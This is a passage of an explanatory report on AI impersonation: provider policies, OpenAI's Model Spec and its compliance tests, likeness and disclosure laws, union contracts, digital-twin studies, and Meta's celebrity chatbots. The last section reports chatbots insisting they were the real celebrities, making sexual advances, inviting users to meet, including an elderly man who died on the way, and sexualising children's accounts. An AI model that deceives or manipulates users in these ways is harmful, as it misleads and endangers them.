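Inworld AI, which sells voice models to developers, separates impersonation from AI disclosure more cleanly than the larger companies do. It bans impersonating someone "without consent or legal right", and requires customers to make sure chatbots tell people they are AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Both rules fall under a general ban on causing harm by intentionally deceiving others. The phrase "legal right" helps satirists, since a lawful parody doesn't need consent, but what counts as lawful varies by country.

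The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs is unusual in letting people file a report if they think somebody has used their voice without consent. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 October, the company then considers the content's purpose and the circumstances, and can remove content or close the account. Attempts to break the policy count as violations even if they fail. The policy also covers copies of the software that run offline or on a customer's own device under a written agreement.

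ElevenLabs says in a help article, *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload*, that it can trace any audio its models generate to the user responsible. This makes misuse worth reporting, but it does little for the person who receives a five-minute call, who has usually acted by the time anyone complains. The person imitated may never learn that the call took place.

| Provider and date | Does the subject's consent matter? | Does telling the listener matter? | Exceptions |
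|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general policy, 20 November 2026 | Yes, if the likeness could pass as authentic | Yes, as a way to avoid confusion | Case by case, for approved partners |
| OpenAI, Prompt-to-Voice, 13 November 2026 | Yes, always, and it must be express | Yes, always | None listed |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Only where the law requires it | Yes, if the requester means to deceive | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit |
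| Anthropic, undated | Only where the law requires it | Yes | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
| Inworld AI | Yes, unless the requester has a legal right | Yes, unless it is obvious | "Legal right" |
| ElevenLabs, 9 October 2026 | Yes, and voice owners can report misuse | Part of the context it reviews | Judged in context |

### The five requests under these rules

The next table applies the impersonation, likeness and disclosure rules to the five requests from the previous section. The clone that answers its owner's calls appears twice because all four providers treat it differently if it does not introduce itself as AI. "Open" means the provider's wording does not settle whether the request is allowed.

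| Request | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Inworld AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing a pay talk with one's boss, by text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parody of a politician in a voice like theirs, introduced as parody | Open | Yes | Yes | Open |
| One's own clone answers calls and says it is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same clone says nothing about being AI | Open | Open | No | No |
| Chatbot of a dead parent, by text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
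| Video double of a finance chief, unknown to the chief and the staff | No | No | No | No |

The providers' rules all allow the pay rehearsal because the only person reading it is the employee who asked for it. The boss has not consented, but under OpenAI's general policy that matters only if the result could confuse someone. If the employee also wants the boss's voice, OpenAI's terms for Prompt-to-Voice would require the boss's express consent, even for a private rehearsal.

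The providers treat the parody differently because only Anthropic exempts parody by name. Google's policy leads to the same result through its disclosure rule. Because the politician has not agreed, the parody's status under OpenAI's policy depends on whether the voice "could confuse authenticity", and a listener who joins after the introduction could well be confused. A cartoonish impression in a preset voice would be much safer. OpenAI also bans the use of its services for political campaigning, so it forbids the sketch if it is part of a campaign.

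Satire can also break rules that have nothing to do with identity. Google forbids "the insulting of others", and Anthropic forbids shaming or humiliating individuals. Taken literally, either rule would forbid most good satire. Google's exception for art could allow a sketch, but Anthropic's parody exemption is in its rule on impersonation and not in its rule on humiliation. Anthropic could therefore use the humiliation rule to ban jokes about ministers, though it seems very unlikely to intend that.

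The silent clone best shows how the providers differ. Its owner has consented, which satisfies OpenAI's likeness rule. OpenAI's ban on deceit probably covers an owner who wants callers to think they have reached a person, but it is less clear that it covers one who never set up a greeting. Google's rule has the same gap, because it requires an intention to deceive. Anthropic closes the gap by requiring customers to disclose that any consumer-facing chatbot or agent that talks directly to outside users is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Inworld AI also asks for disclosure.

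Anthropic's notice requirement suits a chat window better than a phone call, since a caller sees no interface. A single notice at the start is enough to meet it. The notice doesn't have to be repeated for people who join later, and it doesn't have to say whether Maria agreed to the clone or is bound by the clone's promises.

A text chatbot of a dead parent is allowed for the same reason as the pay rehearsal. Google's rule covers people "living or dead", but it doesn't forbid this chatbot because the child knows it is a simulation. It is unclear whether the chatbot could also use the parent's voice. OpenAI requires express consent to reproduce "any person's voice" with Prompt-to-Voice, but does not explain whether this includes the dead or whether an heir can consent for them. Its public statements about Sora suggest that the family could consent, though they were not about private conversations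 with a dead parent. After complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and others in October 2025, the company promised that individuals would be able to decide "how and whether they can be simulated", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For historical figures, Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that OpenAI saw strong free speech interests in letting users depict them, provided that their estates agreed.

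All four companies forbid secretly simulating a finance chief. A fraud drill, in which the chief agrees to be simulated and the company tells staff afterwards, is a harder case. The chief's consent satisfies OpenAI's likeness rule, but the drill works only if it deceives people, and OpenAI's ban on deceit has no exception for training, though the company may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. Google's rules also forbid the drill unless Google accepts that the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic exempts authorised security testing from its rules on breaking into computer systems, but not from its fraud rules, which ban generating content for "social engineering" (tricking people into handing over money or access). A security firm would be wise to get written permission from the provider as well as the chief.

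### Policies for customers and specifications for models

All of these rules are usage policies, which bind the customer as part of the terms of service. When a customer breaks one, the company can act against the account. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user. Google notifies the user first and may restrict the account after repeated violations. Both OpenAI and Google let users appeal. The person being simulated isn't a party to these terms and cannot enforce them, so ElevenLabs' reporting form matters more than it might seem to.

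A behaviour specification describes how the company wants the model to act. The usage policy can make a customer responsible for a deception the model could not detect, whereas the specification can only tell the model what to do with the information it has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's specification covers the model and not the whole product, and that its usage policies set out what it expects of users. Monitoring and enforcement are further layers. The specification is also partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do.

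The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override rules at the "root" and "system" levels. Rules at the "user" level are defaults that an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and candour about what the model can do. They mention no change to the rules on voices.

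The rule most relevant to live simulation is at the system level. A model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or developer has selected, and may vary its tone and pace only as far as a human could vary their own voice. Developers cannot override this rule by showing that the subject agreed, so the specification is stricter here than the usage policy. It still leaves some room for mimicry. A good impressionist can make their own voice sound much more like a politician's, so a model that copied the politician's rhythm and accent in a preset voice would arguably still be within human range.

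By default, the model should not mislead users or third parties, whether by lying or leaving out something important, unless someone with the authority explicitly tells it to. In OpenAI's example, a developer doesn't want customers to know that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, the model is right to answer that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI says the model should follow such requests without trying to "police the truth". It adds that a developer who uses the answers to mislead people may be violating its usage policies.

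It is not obvious how far this applies to a clone of a real person. A clone that claimed to be Maria herself would be telling a much bigger lie than Fred, who hides which model he runs on but still admits to being a bot. Elsewhere, OpenAI allows the model to answer small talk such as "how are you?" naturally where this is unlikely to make the user think it is human, which suggests that the company takes the risk of that confusion seriously. Still, instructions can override the honesty rule, so a developer could argue that the model should stay in character and that the developer would be responsible for the consequences.

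OpenAI writes that it divides the work this way because scams and spam are difficult to deal with in the model's behaviour, as they depend on how people use the content after the model has generated it. In the case of the finance chief's double, the model must refuse if the requester announces a plan to trick the accounts department. If the requester asks only for a persuasive message in the chief's style, the model should normally assume good intentions and help. It should never question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. A model that follows this guidance would therefore not ask whether the chief had agreed, so some other part of the system has to find out.

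That division is reasonable for text, where a message exists before anyone sends it. It is weaker for a live conversation, because the model takes part in the deception as it happens. The accounts clerk asks the model whether it is really the chief, and the model itself requests the transfer. These exchanges provide much more evidence of deception than the requester's instructions did, so OpenAI's rule against helping with illicit behaviour could reasonably make the model stop. A provider that relied only on its usage policy would miss this chance to have the model detect the deception and end it.

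The specification also covers things that usage policies mostly ignore. The model may not build a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and it should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that could lead to distress. Both are root-level rules, so users cannot waive them. The model can answer the grieving child in the parent's manner, but should not encourage the child to give up friends for the chatbot or to believe that the parent is really speaking. OpenAI also tells the model to go along with role-play and creative requests without imposing a neutral point of view, so the simulated boss can be unfair about the pay rise if the real boss would be.

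### Tests of whether models comply

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not yet fully match the specification. Training can lag behind changes to the specification or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently in a new situation. A request to play a real person in a live call is unusual enough that any of these problems could occur.

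Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well six OpenAI models complied with the company's Model Spec. With help from models such as GPT-5, they wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the specification, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking read the specification, the conversation and the note, then graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant only if its median grade was 6 or 7.

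| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the clauses by importance or by how often each situation comes up. The older models were also graded against a specification that had changed since their training. The comparison between models is more informative and shows real improvement up to GPT-5 Thinking but little after it.

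The test is a weak guide to live simulation. It covers only text, so it cannot show whether a speaking model keeps to its preset voice. It averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and most are everyday requests from users who, unlike fraudsters, are not trying to trick the model. The results include no separate score for requests to play real people, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

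*SpecEval* (2025), a broader comparison, used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, such as legal or medical advice. The lower score on political manipulation may mean that the model would also manipulate people when simulating a politician, since the role calls for persuasion. This is a guess, because these prompts also were not specifically about real people.

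A test of these rules could vary one fact at a time. It could ask the model to play a finance chief with no explanation, then with a claim that the chief had agreed, and then with a hint that the staff must not find out. Midway through the conversation, the simulated listener could ask whether they were talking to the real person. The grader would also have to choose which document to apply. Under OpenAI's specification, a model that helps someone who has given no sign of bad intent has behaved as OpenAI wants, even if that person goes on to use the conversation for fraud. A model could therefore score highly for following its instructions in a conversation that led to fraud.

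## What laws and union contracts require

People who are impersonated, as Benedetto Vigna was, cannot enforce a provider's usage policy, but the law gives them some claims of their own. Some rules apply when anyone uses a person's likeness, some when a listener does not know that AI is talking, and some when a caller deceives people for gain. A single phone call can break all three kinds of rule. Depending on the rule, the person who requested the imitation, the company that supplied the model or the platform that carried the result may be liable.

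### Rights in one's own likeness

In the United States, the oldest protection is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Most states recognise some version of it, but Rosenberg points out that not all do. California's statute lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising without their consent. It does not apply to an employee who rehearses a pay talk with a simulated boss, because the employee isn't selling anything.

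These laws do not always cover imitated voices. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her after Midler turned the job down. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that California's statute covered only her actual voice, but it let her sue under judge-made law, which forbade deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. That rule does little for an accountant whose voice a fraudster clones, since the accountant is not famous and the fraudster is not using the voice in advertising.

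Providers can be liable too. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a text-to-speech company, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims but let their claims under the state's publicity statute go ahead. The judge did not decide whether Lovo had violated the statute, but the ruling suggests that a company can't escape it by leaving out the person's name.

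Newer measures are aimed at digital copies and reach beyond advertising.

| Measure | Status | Who is liable | Does it cover live output? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Whoever makes the copy public; whoever distributes a tool made mainly for unauthorised copies | Yes, if the public can hear or see it | News, comment, scholarship, satire and parody |
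| California, replicas of the dead | In force since January 2025 | Whoever produces or distributes the replica | Only within an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording | News, satire, parody, documentary and biography |
| US, NO FAKES Act | Bill; a Senate committee approved it in June 2026 | Whoever makes the replica public; makers of some tools; platforms | Yes, if transmitted to the public, in the 2025 text | News, documentary, comment, satire and parody |
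| Denmark, copyright amendment | Bill; the government introduced it in October 2026 | Whoever makes the imitation public; platforms must remove it | Public streams, but not private calls | Satire, parody and social criticism, within limits |

Tennessee's act defines a voice to include a simulation of it, which closes the gap that Midler's case exposed. Its clause on tools applies only when a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness without permission. A website that offers clones of named singers fits that description, but a general voice model that can copy anyone probably doesn't, because most of its uses are lawful.

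California and New York have also regulated the contracts by which people sell their voices. Since January 2025, both states have refused to enforce a clause that permits a digital replica if three things are true:

- the replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically;
- the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for them.

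These laws target open-ended consent, but they only partly solve the problem for live simulation. A court may well accept "answering players' questions in character" as a specific enough description of the use, even though the person consenting can't know in advance what the simulation will say.

California's and New York's protections for the dead mostly cover famous people, so a chatbot built from an ordinary parent's letters falls outside both. California's law lasts 70 years after death and sets damages of at least $10,000, but it covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. New York's covers performers for 40 years after death. It originally allowed some unauthorised replicas if they carried a disclaimer, but in December 2025 the state moved to requiring the consent of heirs or executors.

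#### The federal bill

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act, would give everyone in the country a right in their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026) by a unanimous vote (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). By mid-July the bill was headed to the full Senate (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Some senators had raised free speech concerns that they expected to settle before a floor vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

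The NO FAKES Act would affect platforms most. They would have to take down replicas that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts their liability at up to $750,000 per work and reports that they would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. American law generally shields websites from liability for what users post, except in intellectual property cases, and federal courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The bill would probably end that dispute, since it would create what McDermott describes as a federal intellectual property right.

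A penalty per work suits songs and videos, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that holds ten thousand conversations in an actor's voice, because either each conversation or the whole service might count as one work.

#### Denmark's bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 that would stop people from sharing realistic digital imitations of others without consent. She hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The start date had already slipped from 1 July 2026, the date set in the government's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. The European Commission sent comments on that draft in February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (2026)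 describes a wider debate in Europe over whether such rights belong in copyright law and whether new rights are needed at all.

The draft would protect the appearance, voice and movement of foreigners as well as Danes, until 50 years after their death. The person imitated would not have to prove that the imitator meant harm. The imitator would owe civil compensation but would not face a fine or prison sentence.

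An imitation counts as "realistic" only if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. According to the draft's commentary, neon green skin and pink eyes would usually prevent that confusion, while discreet fangs might not. The bill would not normally cover an imitation that clearly identifies itself as digitally generated either. It therefore works much like OpenAI's likeness rule, which requires either permission or obvious artificiality, even though it looks like a pure consent rule. People simulated openly against their wishes would get less protection from it than readers of the headlines might expect.

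Satire stays protected unless it is misinformation that seriously endangers others. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports the same limit in the October bill. Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to draw the line and that this would be difficult. Somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking, and she objected to it even if a satire label came at the end. The draft's test gives her some support, because a viewer who sees the label only at the end has been confused for the whole video. In a live conversation, the listener may have acted before hearing the label.

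### Duties to tell the listener

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest disclosure law. It sets duties for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Providers must design systems that talk to people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as images, audio or video that resemble real people or things and would falsely appear authentic.

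The Article 50 obligations took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems placed on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act plainly covers live speech. People must be notified by their first "interaction or exposure", and someone who joins a call late could argue from the word "exposure" that they are owed their own notice. The Act's definition of a deepfake leaves out text, so if a chatbot signs itself as a living senator, the reader need only be told that it is AI. The deployer of a deepfake in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This is still more than Anthropic's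 policy requires for a sketch that is clearly parody.

Article 50 doesn't require the subject's consent, so a company can comply fully while running a labelled copy of someone who objects to it. Other laws may prevent this. According to the commentary on the Danish draft, an imitated voice can be personal data, which a company may process only with consent or on another legal ground.

The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). One section covers marking output, and another covers labelling deepfakes and some published text, with an optional EU icon in three variants. The duty that matters most on a phone call, where nobody can see an icon, is telling people they are talking to AI. The code does not cover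 that duty, which the Commission left to separate guidelines.

China's rules come closer to combining consent with disclosure. Regulations in force since January 2023 require providers of tools for editing faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Providers must also label services that could confuse the public, including dialogue that simulates a real human being, so text is covered. Further measures, in force since September 2025, specify the labels. For audio, a provider can use a spoken notice or a short–long, short–short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI" but tells little to listeners who don't know Morse code.

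The Chinese measures also require platforms to check files for hidden labels and warn viewers. They contain no exemption for parody. A provider may supply output without an audible label if the user asks for it, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. On a live call, the listener then hears no label, although the log may help the police later.

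India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that generate realistic synthetic audio or video must label it, and audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take steps to verify the answers. Platforms that ignore the rules risk losing their legal immunity for users' content, and they must remove content within three hours of a court or government order. The rules exempt routine editing done in good faith but have no general exemption for satire. An opening disclosure can work in a live call if the provider builds it in, but people who join late would miss it.

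### Bans on deceptive use

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden that discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded in February by ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, even when they can converse with the person who answers. The 1991 law restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

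The ruling makes the caller liable and requires the consent of the person called, so Biden's permission would not have made the calls lawful. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and some non-commercial calls, but none for parody, so an unsolicited comic call in a politician's cloned voice can break it. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million under a different law, which forbids falsifying caller ID.

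The ruling does not protect people who phone a company themselves and reach a cloned voice. Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, trial judges in private lawsuits also no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the Act. Most judges would probably still call a cloned voice artificial, but it is less clear how they would treat a person talking through a voice converter.

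Since April 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has forbidden anyone to pose falsely as a government body or business, or as one of its officers or employees, in a way that matters to the victim. The rule applies whatever technology the fraudster uses. It covers a fake finance chief on a live video call if the fraud affects American commerce, but not a fake grandson, because he represents no organisation. It needs no exception for parody or news, since neither depends on falsely posing as someone in trade.

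The impersonator is liable under that rule. In February 2024 the agency proposed extending it to cover the impersonation of any individual, and to cover companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them for that purpose. It had adopted neither change by April 2025, the rule's first anniversary. The change for suppliers would matter more to AI companies than any labelling rule, because a provider that ignored repeated complaints about a customer could also be liable.

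### Speech generated from a performer's voice

Union contracts regulate employers who want to use a performer's voice without having the performer record the lines, a group these laws often leave out. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, went on strike against major video game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. Its members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement in July 2025.

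Under the agreement, a game company must disclose its plans for a digital replica and get the performer's consent, which must describe the intended use. These terms cover speech that a game generates from the replica during play, so consent to patch a few scripted lines does not extend to a character that chats freely with players. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This is easy to apply to unrecorded dialogue but harder for a character already on sale, because each reply is new material and suspending consent could silence the character in the middle of a game.

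The agreement binds only the companies that sign it, not the supplier of the voice model or a fan who clones an actor at home.

The dispute over Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, an online game made by Epic Games, began during the strike. On 16 May 2025 Epic added a Vader who could talk with players, using a Google language model for the words and ElevenLabs' technology for the voice. The character spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died in September 2024 and whose family had approved its use. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic patched it the same day.

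Three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. The charge named Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union objected that the company had replaced its members' work without giving notice or bargaining over terms, and it pointed out that other actors had been matching Vader's voice in games for years. It did not dispute the family's right to license Jones's voice.

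Epic had done well by the person it copied and by the players, because the family had agreed and players knew they were talking to software. The complaint came from actors who would otherwise have been hired, and consent to the copying does not answer it. Epic could plausibly reply that no actor could improvise with millions of players at once, so the live Vader took nobody's job. But the union compares it with an ordinary scripted Vader, which would have needed an actor. A model can hardly settle this question in the middle of a conversation, and labour law gives it to the employer and the union.

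### Calls that leave nothing to remove

The newest likeness laws are designed for copies that end up somewhere public. The Danish draft would protect people only against imitations "made available to the general public", and according to its commentary, the rules are meant mainly to trigger platforms' existing duty to remove illegal content. The takedown provisions in the NO FAKES Act and the Indian rules also work only if there is something a platform can find and delete. A fraudulent call to one executive is over before anyone can report it and leaves nothing to take down unless someone recorded it.

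Older criminal law does apply to the caller. Denmark already punishes identity theft with a fine or up to six months in prison, and it punishes fraud separately. But according to the draft's commentary, identity theft is normally prosecuted privately, so the person imitated has to bring a case against a caller who has probably hidden their name.

Labelling duties are weak on such calls for a different reason, which is that a fraudster using a voice clone will not disclose it, whatever Article 50 requires of deployers. Hidden marks from the provider help only if something on the listener's side checks for them during the call. The provider's duty to build in a notice would help more, but it applies to AI systems intended to interact with people, and with a voice converter a human does the talking. If the person who called the Ferrari executive used a converter, its maker would still have no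 duty today to tell the executive that the voice was false.

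## Text chatbots that speak as a named person

Simulating someone is easiest in text, because the requester needs no recording or portrait, and often only a name. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton points out that anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and type "edit this the way Casey Newton would". The chatbot will do this without his permission.

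### How to build a text persona

With a one-line instruction, the chatbot can draw only on what the language model learned about the person in training. That may be a lot for a columnist with hundreds of published articles, but it is usually nothing for an employee's boss, so the model imitates a typical boss instead.

The developer can supply some of what the model lacks by writing a character profile, which is given to the model before each conversation. It covers the person's biography, opinions, favourite phrases and perhaps some sample replies. The profile keeps the chatbot's manner consistent, but it contains only what its writer knew and thought worth mentioning.

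Retrieval adds the subject's own words to the model's input. A program splits letters, posts or articles into short passages and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the listener's question in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the input. The chatbot can then quote the subject, and the listener can check the quotation. But the search usually returns something even if the subject never wrote about the matter, and the model then has to extrapolate. Models now accept such long inputs that a developer can often skip the search and include all the documents.

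Training a model on a person's writings changes the model itself. The model can pick up the writer's cadence and habits of argument, but it cannot reliably show which text an answer came from. DigiDan, the chatbot that sometimes fooled experts on Daniel Dennett, was trained on his writings.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how much different kinds of material about a person help a language model simulate them. They recruited 1,052 American adults who agreed to be simulated. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, following a script but asking its own follow-up questions. The participants also took the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes) and a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and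 games two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. The team then gave language models different material about each person and counted how often the simulation matched that person's answers to survey questions when it hadn't seen those answers. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of the study.

| What the simulation had to work with | Survey answers that matched the person's |
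|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A persona the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey responses | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey responses | 72.8% |
| A model trained on other participants' self-reports and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The self-written persona did no better than a list of demographic details, which suggests that character profiles may not work well. The interview closed a little under half of the gap between demographics and the participants' own consistency. The trained model did best, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the questions it was tested on. Nobody has such data for a live conversation, where the listener can ask anything. Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how participants played the economic games, so a simulated boss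 in a practice pay negotiation may argue like the real one but make an offer the real one wouldn't.

The claim that these simulations match people about as well as people match themselves is based on the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, which comes to 0.87 for the interviews. Dividing by consistency is a fair way to allow for changes of mind, but about three in ten of the answers a listener hears still differ from the one the person gave.

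### Digital twins facing new questions

Researchers call a simulation built from one individual's own answers a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins using a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other matters. For each twin, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, as input. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the new questions too. In total, the studies had 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

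Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers, as a share of the scale's range. If the person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, accuracy is 0.833. Correlation shows whether the twins of higher-scoring people also score higher.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
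| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what 14 facts already gave, but they did help to rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might put both at 3, while the full twins might put them at 3 and 5. The full twins get the order right, but each is still off by a point, as the demographic twins are.

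The twins' answers were closer to those of the bare model than to those of the people they represented, and they varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also made systematic errors, tending to show knowledge that their humans lacked and to rate targeted advertising as less intrusive than their humans did. They were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and income. Using other base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

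Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, but they calculate them across all the questions that one person answered. Some of that agreement isn't specific to the person, because a simulation can match most people fairly well by agreeing with statements that nearly everybody accepts. Peng and colleagues compare different people on the same question, which better tests whether a simulation captures a particular person.

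*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its experiments, models predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. A separate test gave the models each person's true personality scores. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. Because most people are near the average, a model can have a low average error this way and still be wrong about the people who are not. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

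Each of these twins began with someone who answered hours of questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead uses answers that people have already given, in survey panels like those that market research firms hold. Companies also collect such records through loyalty schemes and customer databases. If these records prove good enough, a firm could build a twin of a customer who has never heard of such twins.

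### Meta's celebrity chatbots

The best-known text personas were made without this careful preparation. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp using the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool for building chatbots. A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" Swifts, as well as one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta called her chatbots product testing. Users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times, according to the chatbots' own counters, though that total includes her invented characters.

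Reuters tested the celebrity chatbots for several weeks and found that they often insisted they were the real actors and singers, made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. One of the Swift chatbots invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville. The adult celebrities' chatbots produced photorealistic intimate pictures when testers asked for them. Meta had also let users publish chatbots of child celebrities, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said its tools should not have produced any pictures of these children.

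Meta's rules banned "direct impersonation", but Stone told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some had no label. Labelling them would not have been enough, because a chatbot that claims to be the real Taylor Swift contradicts the label, and the user has to decide which to believe. There was also no evident joke in the characters. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the legal exception for transformed work, because they simply used the stars' images.

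Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, raised a concern about physical safety. Stalkers already threaten celebrities, and a chatbot that flirts in a star's name may encourage an obsessive fan to look for her.

Meta took down the employee's chatbots soon after Reuters began trying them, and about a dozen others shortly before the story ran. Stone would not say why. Meta also made changes after a series of reports about children. Some months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had found Meta chatbots, some modelled on celebrities, talking about sex to accounts registered as children's. Within days, 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* reported that accounts registered to minors could no longer open the chatbot-building tool. PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report* said the company added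 guardrails for teenagers after a separate Reuters story about its internal guidelines. In October 2025 Meta previewed parental controls for teenagers' chats with AI characters, and said it would start rolling them out early in 2026.

Age limits and parental controls protect young users, but they give Swift no say over a chatbot that uses her name. Her permission would not have prevented every problem. Meta had created an earlier persona in collaboration with the influencer Kendall Jenner. A variant of it invited a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York City, and he fell on the way and died. Reuters does not report whether Jenner had agreed to the variant.

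### Advice in the names of real writers

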